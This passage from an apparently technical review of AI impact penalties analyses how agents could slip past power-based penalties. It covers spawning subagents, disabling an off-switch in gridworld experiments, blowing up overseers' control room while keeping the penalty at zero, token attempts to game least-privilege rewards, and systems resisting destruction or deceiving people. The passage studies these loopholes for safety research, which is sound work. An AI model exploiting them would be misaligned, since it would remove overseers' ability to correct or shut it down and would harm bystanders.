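Another suggestion was to use the previous state as the baseline. Armstrong objected that this distorts the comparison for goals whose rewards vary over time, and that it doesn't prevent the agent from creating a subagent.

### The difficulty of counting subagents

An obvious repair is to add the subagent's power to the agent's. When the subagent stands above the red button, it could go south, and the agent could have programmed it to do so. But the designers would need to define a subagent and then list the policies it could have followed.

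In Armstrong's counterexample, the agent sets a boulder rolling along the short corridor to the blue button instead of building a robot. It makes no sense to ask how well the boulder could pursue the auxiliary goal as it passes the red button, because its momentum carries it past. The robot's program carries the robot past the button just as surely. Both are physical objects whose paths the agent has fixed in advance, and it is hard to state a rule that counts unused abilities for the robot but not for the boulder.

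A critic of Armstrong's argument thought the penalty could catch subagents without identifying them if it included an auxiliary goal that rewards every state except the one before the subagent existed. The forecast stays in that state if the agent builds nothing and remains idle, but leaves it if the agent builds a subagent that moves about, and the penalty then applies. Armstrong replied in his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that this requires a general way to recognise a subagent, a problem he suspects nobody can solve. He added that the penalty for creating a subagent must exceed the penalties the agent would incur without one, and a subagent has very fine control over those.

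The critic answered that the designers only need to recognize the starting state. That seems right, but such a goal would penalize any lasting change to the world, including much of the work the designers want.

Another reader suggested removing the comparison with inaction, so that the penalty would depend on how well anyone in the environment could achieve the auxiliary goal. The reader recognized that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at that goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish a subagent from a human. People settle similar questions with elaborate rules about responsibility. If a couple's son breaks a vase, for example, who is to blame depends partly on his age. The reader concluded that a robust penalty would need some of that detail. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact.

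Nayebi avoids the problem of recognition by making the creation of a subagent an explicit action, called spawn. Every subagent created this way inherits the agent's five ranked utilities, so it has to accept shutdown and limit its impact as its creator does. This helps only with subagents created through spawn. Nayebi also proves that no general test can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Given any computer program, one can construct an agent that misbehaves if the program eventually stops and stays idle otherwise, so a perfect test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent that misbehaves only after those steps would pass.

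Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of building a subagent. The penalty counts the human's power the same way it counts a subagent's. The agent's measured power includes everything the human could do for it if the human would follow any order, but excludes the human's power if the human has become committed to the agent's project and no longer listens to the agent.

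The penalty can also miss power that goes to the agent's owner. In a discussion of Turner's proposals, a reader imagined an AI that invents a much better solar cell, making its owner richer and more powerful at other people's expense, and assumed that the penalty would forbid this. Turner replied that even an ideal version would not directly penalize an agent for increasing its user's power. If the owner would spend the new fortune on whatever the agent requested, the agent's attainable utility would rise and the penalty would apply. But an owner who keeps control of the money can become as powerful as the invention allows without increasing the agent's penalty.

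## What experiments show when half of the penalty is removed

Two groups of researchers have run agents with half of an impact penalty removed. Both stopped penalizing gains in power and kept penalizing losses, the reverse of what Turner did in 2020. Their results show what penalizing losses alone can do, but the effects of penalizing only gains have to be derived from the formulas.

### Five small worlds

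Turner and colleagues tested their original two-sided penalty in five gridworlds, small grids where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. In four of them, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square. In the fifth, called Offset, it earns the point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each world also contains something the designers care about but left out of the reward. If the agent spoils it, the researchers deduct 2 points from a score the agent never sees.

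The penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A learning agent learned by trial and error, over 6,000 episodes, how well it could pursue each goal. Planning agents then used these values and a perfect model of the world to choose the best plan for the next nine steps. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. The table compares two of the planners with an ordinary learning agent with no penalty.

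| World | Unwanted behaviour | No penalty | Two-sided | Decrease-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
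| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In Correction, the agent is switched off after two steps, before it can reach the goal, unless it disables the switch. An agent can therefore pass only by leaving its task unfinished. The agent penalized only for decreases in power had no reason to do that, because staying on, like hiding in the factory, does not reduce its power.

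These outcomes barely changed with the length of the forecast, as long as it covered the event that mattered. The learning agent with the two-sided penalty, which had no forecast, also disabled the switch. Five random goals were enough for it to behave well otherwise.

### The same comparison with tuned weights

Krakovna and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty more systematically. They combined several measures of change with either an absolute difference, which makes the penalty two-sided, or a truncated difference, which makes it decrease-only. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

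The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score. This gave every penalty its best chance, an advantage it would lack outside a laboratory, where designers have no hidden score to consult.

In the off-switch world, with a baseline of inaction since the start, agents with the two-sided versions of the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties left the switch alone, but agents with the decrease-only versions still disabled it. No penalty weight could have prevented this, because the agent in the baseline is off and can achieve nothing, so nothing a running agent does counts as a loss by comparison.

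The result depends on how the comparison treats shutdown. With the starting state as the baseline, even the decrease-only agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible and makes every state in which it still works unreachable. (In Turner and colleagues' study, the version with a starting-state baseline disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. Krakovna and colleagues could choose much larger weights, which may explain the disagreement.) The two kinds of penalty also gave the same result in another test world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The team had no results there for the stepwise inaction baseline, because their forecasts assumed a deterministic world and this one was random.

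The two studies had similar results for the crate. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, an agent with no penalty pushed the crate into the corner, while both the two-sided and the decrease-only agents took the longer, safer route almost every time. Turner and colleagues' decrease-only agent also kept clear of the person. Penalizing decreases was therefore enough to protect the crate and the person, and the penalty on increases was needed only for the off-switch.

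Krakovna and colleagues also note that penalizing both increases and decreases can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does. A two-sided penalty punishes preventing an accident as much as causing one.

### Predictions for a penalty on gains alone

Neither study tested the one-sided penalty, so the predictions below are derived from the formulas rather than taken from published findings. They assume the same settings as Turner and colleagues, including the random goals, the stepwise inaction baseline and the nine-step forecast, but don't penalize losses of power.

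In a static world, an agent can gain very little in one step. If it waits, it can still make the same move one step later, so

V after waiting ≥ γ × V after acting

With γ = 0.996, no move can raise attainable utility by more than 1/0.996 − 1, or about 0.4%. At λ = 0.67, this keeps the penalty below 0.003 per step and at most about 0.05 over a 20-step episode, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing.

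In Options, the agent will probably push the crate into the corner. The push makes some states unreachable and no new ones reachable, so its effect is almost entirely a loss of power, which isn't penalized. A larger λ would not help, since it would increase only the penalty for gains.

In Damage, the agent will probably walk into the person. The person moves, so an agent that waits may need a few steps to get another chance, but each step adds at most 0.4% to the measured gain.

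In Offset, the agent should rescue the vase and then leave it alone. The rescue may be penalized as a gain in power, but the one-sided penalty is never larger than the two-sided one, and the two-sided agent still rescued the vase. Afterwards, doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the agent would not reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.

**Interference.** The agent should let the pallet pass, because blocking it earns no reward and lowers no penalty.

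In Correction, the penalty can apply both when the agent disables the switch and when it reaches the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces the agent's attainable utility for all 30 auxiliary goals to zero. Turner and colleagues point out that a two-sided penalty for this loss equals λ, so the agent never finishes a level if λ is above 1. The penalty for disabling the switch is about λ with a forecast and tiny without one, as in the earlier off-switch example.

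| Version | Charge for disabling the switch | Charge for reaching the goal | Disables the switch if λ is below | Result at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, no forecast | 0.004λ | λ | About 1 | Disables it |
| Two-sided, with forecast | λ | λ | About 0.5 | Leaves it alone |
| Decrease-only, with forecast | 0 | λ | About 1 | Disables it |
| One-sided, with forecast | λ | 0 | About 1 | Disables it (predicted) |
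| One-sided, no forecast | 0.004λ | 0 | 10 or more | Disables it (predicted) |

The arithmetic reproduces the three published results. It also suggests that the two-sided planner left the switch alone partly because losses were penalized. At λ = 0.67, disabling the switch and then finishing the task would have incurred a total penalty of 1.34 for a reward of 1. Without the penalty on losses, the total falls to 0.67, which is less than the reward.

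At the published weight, a one-sided planner should fail Options, Damage and Correction and pass the other two worlds, just like the agent with no penalty. Raising the weight λ slightly above 1 should make it pass Correction as well. Designers could do this because the one-sided penalty doesn't punish finishing a task, whereas a two-sided agent with the same weight would never finish one.

A one-sided penalty should also do better than the others with a starting-state baseline. In the sushi world, the agent takes the dish off the belt because it is penalized for losses, so an agent penalized only for gains would have no reason to interfere.

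These worlds are a harsh test for a penalty aimed at power, because staying switched on is almost the only power available in them. A fairer test would include something worth acquiring, such as tools or money, alongside the crate and the person.

### Turner's check of the own-goal penalty

Turner ran one small experiment with the own-goal penalty in the Correction world. The agent disabled the off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. The earlier learning agent, which used a two-sided penalty and auxiliary goals, disabled it for any λ up to 1. By this measure, the new formula is eight times better at making the agent accept shutdown.

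The difference arises because the penalties apply at different points. The earlier agent received almost no penalty until it reached the goal, where the penalty was about λ. Under equation 5, the agent is penalized on the way to the goal but not for reaching it. Every step along the best route brings the agent closer to its reward and earns none yet, so each step is penalized by λ/γ, the maximum for such a step.

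The total therefore grows with the length of the route. With γ = 0.996, eight such steps would make the task not worth doing once λ exceeds about 0.12, close to the 0.125 Turner reported. Twenty steps would lower the limit to about 0.05, and a hundred to about 0.008. Turner gave the general cause of the 0.125 limit but not the step counts, which are inferred from the formula.

If this explanation is right, the off-switch has little to do with the result. At λ = 0.2, the agent leaves the switch alone because the penalty for an eight-step task outweighs the reward, and it would stay just as idle in an empty room with a goal eight steps away. The experiment shows that equation 5 penalizes purposeful action, but not that it penalizes resisting shutdown more than harmless work.

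If Turner had kept the penalty for losing power, the last step to the goal would have been penalized by 250λ, a more extreme case of the one-time delivery described earlier.

Turner left open whether equation 5 would still lead to the mild behaviour he wanted if the environment were richer, and he suggested experiments to find out. No such experiments appear to have been published.

### Recent tests on language-model agents

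No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to penalize a language-model agent only for gains in attainable utility. Researchers have tested related penalties, most of which count the permissions an agent uses or the harm it does. Computing how well an agent could achieve thirty different goals is much harder for a language model than for an agent in a gridworld.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the two-sided form, adding up absolute differences from a baseline action.

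*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalizes an agent for other people's losses rather than its own. In its experiments, language-model agents ask each other for favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports that traced errors back to the agents' earlier changes worked better, reducing harm to 20.7% while the agents granted 87% of favours.

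Several other tests discourage an agent from having power or authority but do not penalize it for lacking them. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents trained to score points in text adventure games. Before each move, the method blended the agent's own preferences with the output of a classifier, a small language model trained to recognize actions that exert power. On a scale where random play scores 100, the original agents scored 164 for their use of power. An equal blend reduced this to 96, and using the classifier alone reduced it to 88. Game points fell from 29.7 to 15.6 with the equal blend and to 11.9 with the classifier alone, which is about what random play earns.

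This method has no reference level for an agent to lower. The classifier evaluates each action separately, without measuring whether the agent ends up more powerful than if it had done nothing. An agent could accumulate power through a series of harmless-looking actions, and the method would flag an action only if it looked like an exercise of power.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied how agents choose between tools with narrow and broad permissions. Each of their 544 test cases offers three tools of each kind, and any of the six can do the job. The eleven models used a broad tool too early in anywhere from under 10% to 64.9% of cases. Temporary faults in the narrow tools made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 cases, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

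The researchers then trained small models with a reward that penalizes early use of broad tools, most heavily when the agent has not tried a narrow one. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 64.9% to 27%. The reward allows a broad tool once the agent has made a serious effort with the narrow ones, which suggests that an agent could make a token attempt with a narrow tool to reduce the penalty for using a broad one. This loophole follows from the design, and the study does not report it happening.

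The closest relative of a one-sided power penalty is in work by Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing files, reading secrets or reaching outside the test environment. Each task has a fixed allowance for each kind. The central part of the penalty is

excess = max(highest authority used − allowance, 0)

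with a separate comparison for each kind of authority. Using less than the allowance earns no credit, and an unused allowance for one kind can't pay for an excess in another.

After training on 1,500 tasks, a language model with 4 billion parameters finished 98.5% of test runs successfully and safely, up from 64.4%. The share of runs in which it succeeded but exceeded its authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that one reached 97.6% and the other two about 86%. On Yang and colleagues' test cases, the same training barely changed the rate of excessive privilege, which went from 45.2% to 45.0%. A further 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on those cases, reduced the rate to 38.1%.

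The fixed allowance protects this penalty from some of the tricks that work on attainable utility. The agent cannot lower the allowance before it acts, and dropping to a lower level and coming back changes nothing because the formula uses the highest level in the whole run. But once the agent has exceeded its allowance, using the same authority again does not raise the maximum. Tu and Tu add a penalty for excess at individual steps, but they cap it. The penalty also does not count authority that the agent holds but never uses, which attainable utility would include.

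The reward also contains terms for success, evidence, blocked actions and forbidden reads. Tu and Tu did not remove these terms one at a time, and they say such tests are still needed to show how much the excess calculation contributes. Turner and colleagues trained agents that differed only in which direction of change was penalized, but nobody has yet done this for Tu and Tu's penalty.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes charging an agent for holding authority as well as for using it. The agent would start with a small baseline of permissions and draw on a limited budget for each extension, with charges that rise with the power it already holds. Extra permissions would lapse after a set time, and the agent could see how much of its budget unused ones were taking and give them up early. A single charge for each gain gives an agent a motive to keep power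 between jobs, which this scheme would remove. But the scheme would also charge more for repeated requests, giving an agent that expects to need a permission again some reason to keep it. How the two charges would balance is unknown because the scheme is still only a proposal.

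## Destroying options that other agents hold

Turner's own-goal penalty has no term for anyone else's power. If an agent burns down a bridge, its penalty depends only on what the agent itself could achieve before and after the fire. A town on the far side may lose its only route to a hospital, but this doesn't affect the penalty unless it changes what the agent can achieve.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier post that set out attainable utility as a measure of impact, Turner considered measuring what humanity can attain instead. He thought this too complicated, and found that the agent's own attainable utility worked better as a proxy. This proxy is good as long as the agent and people rely on the same things. If the agent's deliveries also cross the bridge, burning it lowers the agent's attainable utility, and a two-sided penalty applies. In the gridworld experiments, the agents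 penalized only for losses had no reason to spare the crate and the pacing person except the loss to their own attainable utility.

A two-sided penalty protects other agents' options only indirectly, and never by more than the power the agent itself would lose. If a bridge is worth 2 units of power to the agent and 9 to the town, the two-sided penalty for burning it is 2λ. If only increases in power are penalized, the penalty is zero.

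### Three acts of destruction

The table uses invented figures to show three ways an agent could reduce a town's power from 10 to 1. Measured power is the agent's attainable utility for its own goal, λ is 1, and there is no divisor. Each act is possible only in the current step, so doing nothing leaves both the agent and the town at 10.

| Act | Agent's power | Town's power | Agent to town afterwards | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
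|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving out a town that kept the agent off its land | 10 → 14 | 10 → 1 | 14:1 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoning a lake that only the town uses | 10 → 10 | 10 → 1 | 10:1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burning a bridge that both use | 10 → 8 | 10 → 1 | 8:1 | 2 | 0 |

Driving out the town incurs a penalty because the town was in the agent's way. The penalty would also be 4 if the town had merely moved a fence, since its size has nothing to do with what the victims lose. The agent can also avoid it by destroying something of its own in the same step. If the fire that drives out the town burns 4 units' worth of the agent's stores, the agent's power stays at 10 and the penalty is zero. (Burning the stores one step earlier would not help, because the later gain would then count in full.)

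The lake case differs in that the two-sided penalty is also zero, so the failure doesn't come from leaving losses unpenalized. Turner's original penalty might have registered the poisoning, since some of its thirty random goals would probably have rewarded states with a clean lake. He removed that possible protection when he replaced the random goals with the agent's own.

Only the bridge shows the effect of free losses by themselves. The agent ends up weaker than before, but it was as powerful as the town and is now eight times as powerful. To reach the same ratio by growing, it would have to raise its own power from 10 to 80, for a penalty of 70. (Such ratios make sense only if both figures use the same scale. Attainable utility does not guarantee this, because the agent and the townspeople have different goals.)

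Turner argued in discussion that the danger comes from changes in who has power, and that an agent that is already powerful and has not yet caused a catastrophe adds little to it. By that standard, burning the bridge should count as dangerous, because it greatly changes who has power.

A good reply is that attainable utility already accounts for other people's resistance. If the town could stop the agent from getting what it wants, weakening the town raises the agent's measured power, as in the first row. An advantage over people who were never going to interfere may not matter much.

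The reply holds only if the agent gains more from removing resistance than it loses by doing so. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, and after each step there is a 10% chance that its overseers switch it off for good. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. It has a single chance to blow up the overseers' control room. If the explosion did no other damage, the agent's attainable utility would rise to 10, for a penalty of 4.7λ. But if the explosion also wrecks half of the agent's machines, it will earn only 0.5 points per step, and its attainable utility will be 5.0. Because this is slightly lower than before, the one-sided penalty is zero, even though the overseers can no longer switch the agent off.

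Like the dormant agent's upgrade, this trade is attractive only if the task's discount factor is higher than the penalty's. If the task's is 0.99 while the penalty's is still 0.9, working under supervision is worth about 9.2 to the agent and working without it is worth 50. A two-sided penalty would be only 0.26λ, so restoring the penalty for losses would not help much here unless λ were very large.

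### Using up power the agent already has

An agent can also destroy options by spending what it owns. Turner's earlier post gives the example of a machine that paints cars pink. Painting some cars has little impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has an enormous one, because hardly anything else is possible afterwards. The post divides all departures from inaction into those that enlarge the range of outcomes the agent can still reach and those that shrink it. Turner argued that no plan can avoid both, so a penalty on changes in either direction would cover everything the agent might do, whereas a penalty only on increases covers just the first kind.

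Suppose an agent controls a town's entire stock of steel, enough for 100 cars, and earns 1 point per pink car. The original two-sided penalty measures the agent's power by how well it could achieve other goals, such as building bridges or pipes. If the full stock is worth 100 points under each of these goals, making one car lowers the average by 1 and using all the steel lowers it by 100. The penalties are λ and 100λ, which is roughly the distinction Turner wanted between making a few cars and filling the universe with them. A one-sided penalty is zero in both cases because the agent's power only falls.

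Turner saw it as an advantage that equation 5 lets an agent use up a one-off opportunity, such as the one-time delivery, without penalty. But the steel is also a one-off opportunity. Suppose the agent can turn all of it into cars in a single step, for 100 points, with γ = 0.9. Its attainable utility falls from 100 to 0, and the divisor is 100 − 90 = 10, so a two-sided version of equation 5 gives a penalty of 10λ. The penalty for the delivery, worth 5 points, was also 10λ. Because the new divisor cancels the size of the opportunity, restoring the penalty for losses would not distinguish delivering a parcel from using up a town's steel.

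A penalty on gains restricts how an agent acquires power, but not how it uses the power it was given for its job, and designers often have to give it a good deal. An agent that runs a reservoir can drain it without first becoming more powerful. The penalty also does not cover accidental gains. When a reader asked about these, Turner answered that the penalty applies only to gains the agent expects. An agent that unexpectedly inherits a fortune therefore incurs no penalty for receiving the money or for spending it on something ruinous. But it cannot avoid the penalty by deliberately seeking luck, because a lottery ticket counts at its expected value.

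### The assistant with a dead patient

The example of the health assistant that does best when its owner is dead came up in a discussion of Turner's outline of the idea, before he published equation 5. A reader had begun to object that some catastrophic acts, such as killing someone, do not make an agent more powerful, but then noticed that the outline penalized both gains and losses of power. That seemed to answer the objection, since an agent would not press a button that blows up the earth if it were penalized for losing all its power along with everyone else.

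Turner replied that penalizing only increases should work just as well. The reader answered with the example of the assistant, as one case of "any objective that can be achieved by just destroying stuff." Turner said that such harm was not a catastrophe in his sense and referred to a similar definition in *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's long-term future.

Whether equation 5 would protect the owner depends on when the assistant gets its reward. Suppose the owner is ill a tenth of the time, so the assistant earns 0.9 points per step while the owner is alive and 1 point for every step after the owner's death. Killing the owner takes one step, which still earns 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the state after the killing is worth 10. The state after doing nothing is worth 9.9, because the assistant could still kill the owner one step later. The difference of 0.1 is divided by 0.09,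 so the penalty is 1.11λ. Before the penalty, killing the owner earns the assistant 0.9 points more in total than never doing so, so the owner is safe if λ is above about 0.81.

So the own-goal penalty counts this killing as a gain in power, although people wouldn't ordinarily call it one. A penalty based on auxiliary goals might not count it as a gain.

Suppose the assistant earns 5 points once, when the owner's medical file closes with no illness outstanding. The owner's death closes the file. Equation 5 ignores the 5 points because they arrive immediately. The assistant's attainable utility then falls from 5 to 0, but the equation doesn't penalize decreases, so the penalty is zero at any λ. Under a two-sided version, the penalty would be 10λ, as for the delivery, and the assistant would spare the owner at any λ above 0.5. These calculations apply Turner's formula to the reader's example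 and do not come from the exchange.

One of the two premises of Turner's reply is that the owner's death is not a catastrophe. But his published definition says a catastrophe destroys someone's ability to get what they want, and death does that to the owner. The premise is true only if "someone" means humanity, as the reference to Ord suggests. Even then, its truth depends on how many assistants there are. If a company sells ten million of them with the same objective, each with its own penalty, ten million people could die while every penalty stays at zero, because no agent has become more powerful.

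The other premise is that agents have reason to kill or destroy mainly when it brings them power. This is plausible for goals like making paperclips, where more resources always help, but less plausible for tasks that are about getting rid of something. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) mentions an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. Deleting every file would also eliminate the virus, and it would leave the agent with less power than before.

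Destruction can be a catastrophe for humanity even if the agent gains no power, as in the example of the button that blows up the earth. Pressing the button incurs no penalty when only increases in power are penalized. It could also satisfy a goal that designers might actually choose, such as "as few sick people as possible", because an empty planet has no sick people. Turner's conjecture makes an exception for goals that value harm for its own sake, but that exception doesn't cover this goal. The penalty applies if the agent first has to build a weapon, but not if its job already gives it the means of destruction.

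Turner suggested that the threat of shutdown is another safeguard. As long as the agent has not gained power over people, they can switch it off when they dislike what it is doing, and a clever agent would foresee this and avoid breaking things. The threat can deter an agent with a long future. If it earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.9, shutdown takes away up to 10 points, but the agent would still do something destructive that earned 12 points at once. The assistant with the medical file has nothing left to lose after its 5 points, so the threat does not deter it. The safeguard also fails if the destruction removes the people who would operate the switch.

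### Preserving future tasks

Several proposals would penalize the destruction of options directly. Krakovna and her co-authors explain that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things in the same place later. For example, a future task might be to put flowers in a vase that the agent has broken. Their method therefore rewards the agent, during its current task, for being able to carry out possible future ones. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the world, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

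On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere, as in the sushi world. It would take a sandwich away from a person who is about to eat it. To prevent this, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. In a world without randomness, the reward for each future task is

γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal and n′ is the number the reference agent would need. With γ = 0.9, suppose both could reach the vase in two steps, for a reward of 0.81. If the agent breaks the vase, it can never reach the goal and the reward falls to 0. If it moves one step closer, the reward stays at 0.81, because the reference agent still needs two steps. For the sandwich, the reward is 0 whether or not the agent takes it, since the reference agent let the person eat it. Krakovna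 and her co-authors proved that in a deterministic world an agent with no other reward has no reason to depart from the baseline.

The proof does not cover worlds with chance events. Krakovna explained the difficulty on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will come in and eat the food. The agent should leave the food for the person if they are coming, and should not destroy it even if they aren't. An average over the two possibilities does not give the right comparison for either. Researchers can repeat the same random events with and without the agent's actions in a simulation, but not in the real world.

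The method is in effect a decrease-only penalty, so it would fill part of the gap left by penalties that ignore losses. It would penalize burning the bridge and poisoning the lake if the description of the world includes them. It would not protect people's control over things, because n counts only the steps that the agent needs. Suppose a shopkeeper has the only key to a storeroom and will open it for the agent on request, which takes three steps. If the agent takes the key, it can open the door in two steps, and the shopkeeper can no longer get in. The agent's reward for future tasks in the storeroom stays at 0.9³. It loses only a little reward on goals in which the shopkeeper has the key, because it could hand the key back in a step or two.

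Krakovna confirmed in the interview that all the methods in this family are about the agent preserving its own future options. She also warned that an agent with an incentive to interfere may try to control its surroundings so that people cannot eliminate options.

### Putting other people's prospects into the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticize earlier work for considering only the agent's own future abilities. They add other people's expected future reward to the agent's. In the basic version, the agent first finishes its task and other people then act in the world it leaves behind. At the final step, the agent's reward becomes

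α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × average of other people's expected future reward

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent needs a probability distribution over how valuable each final state might be to others, but it does not need to know who is present or what they want.

If γ and α₁ are 1 and burning the bridge earns the agent 5 points, the agent burns it whenever 9 × α₂ is less than 5, which means α₂ is below about 0.56. The penalty now depends on the town's loss and not on the agent's own power.

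An average lets one person's gain offset another's loss. If two people each have prospects worth 10, and the agent leaves one with 1 and the other with 25, the average rises from 10 to 13. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer other versions of the formula that handle this differently.

| What the agent receives for other people | Nobody affected | One at 1, the other at 25 | Effect on the agent's reward |
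|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 10 | 13 | Rises by 3 |
| The average, with no credit above the starting level | 10 | 5.5 | Falls by 4.5 |
| The worst-off person's prospects | 10 | 1 | Falls by 9 |

The middle version penalizes only decreases in other people's power, so it naturally complements a penalty that covers only increases in the agent's own. The researchers point out that the agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. For instance, it could take someone's tools and give them money of equal value, leaving that person's total power unchanged.

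This version also compares people's prospects with their level at the start. That is harmless if other people wait until the agent has finished. If they act at the same time, the agent has a reason to stop them from lowering their own prospects, as with the sandwich. For that case, the researchers use another formula, which gives the agent a share of the reward that other people are likely to be receiving. An agent that carries a shared tool around all day then has a reason to return it. But this formula counts what people get, not what they could have got by choosing differently.

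The agent may also never finish. If other people's prospects are poor, the final step brings it a negative reward, which it can postpone by working forever. The researchers prove that it will finish if every step of work lowers its total reward, future rewards count in full, and it always has a way to finish.

### Measuring a bystander's power

People can lose power even when everything they might want still exists. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. This measure, empowerment, is the mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world a few steps later. If a person has four equally likely options and each leads to a different state, empowerment is 2 bits. If an assistant makes all four lead to the same state, empowerment is 0, even if the assistant could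 still reach the other states itself. The shopkeeper's empowerment would therefore fall when the key is lost.

The researchers placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small gridworlds, and trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random. The bystander was disempowered in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps and tried to infer the user's goal. They tended to freeze the bystander whenever the user and bystander were close together. When assistants with the same abilities maximized the user's empowerment instead, they produced the lowest figure, probably because their calculations already allowed for a bystander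 moving at random.

None of these assistants had a penalty for gaining power. A one-sided penalty would have discouraged freezing only if the bystander had been limiting what the assistant could do.

One result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. An assistant that moves boxes at random will presumably free the bystander now and then, so leaving the box alone looks like a loss by comparison. It would count as no harm if the baseline were an assistant that does nothing.

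The team also trained the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The researchers weighted both people equally, but they acknowledge that nothing determines whom an assistant should put first, and that with many bystanders it would need to know what each of them can do.

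### Making human power the objective

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and give the AI system no task at all except to increase human power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version of the formula from a list of axioms. The system does not try to find out what people want. It considers a wide range of goals they might have and estimates C, the discounted probability that a person would reach a given goal, allowing for human mistakes. One person's power, in bits, is then

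I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

An agent that can reliably choose among eight outcomes has 3 bits. Squaring C favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, whereas a choice between two coin tosses, where the agent can achieve each of four outcomes with a probability of one half, gives 0.

The formula for a whole population protects the weakest:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

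With ξ = 1, a person who has ten reliable options adds 1/10 to the sum, and a person with only one adds 1. If two people have ten options each, the sum is 0.2 and P is about 2.3 bits. If the system leaves one of them with a single option, the sum is at least 1 and P is at most 0, however many options the other person gains. Higher values of ξ extend this protection. With ξ = 2, reducing one person from two options to one outweighs any gain for three others who also started with two.

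A system with this objective would have strong reasons not to burn the bridge or poison the lake, but it would also have reasons to do things that a one-sided penalty is meant to prevent. In one of their toy models, Heitzig and Potham show that the system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because people who rely on its help would permanently lose power without it. If people would press pause too often, or depend on the system too heavily, it would disable the pause button as well. Its incentive to stay on grows as it becomes more useful. As a partial remedy for dependence, they suggest making the system assume that it might at any time start to act at random, or even to minimize human power.

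The system might also become much more powerful than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. The objective does not penalize this. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether such a gain is a problem if people gain power too.

Designers could combine the two approaches. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system with another goal could be constrained not to let human power fall over time or below its starting level, though they add that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. An agent with this constraint and a one-sided penalty on its own power could not burn the bridge. But it would have a motive to stop a shopkeeper from selling the shop and retiring, because that would leave the shopkeeper with fewer options. Comparing human power with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing avoids this problem, at least where the agent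 can predict what people would have done.

The penalty could instead apply to increases in the ratio of the agent's power to people's. If it were λ times the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, burning the bridge would incur a penalty of 3λ and driving out the town 3.8λ. An agent could then become as powerful as it liked if it raised people's measured power at the same rate, perhaps by giving them options they would never use. It could also lower its own measured power with the self-imposed restrictions and subagents described earlier. Both loopholes follow from the definitions, but nobody appears to have tested them.

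An agent whose reward depends on human power has a reason to influence how that power is measured. Turner noted a problem with using people's own estimates of what they can attain. A driver about to go over a cliff will lower that estimate on noticing the danger, so an agent rewarded for keeping the estimate high has a reason to distract the driver. Heitzig and Potham use the system's estimates instead, but these depend partly on what people believe about one another, so the system might deceive people if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts.

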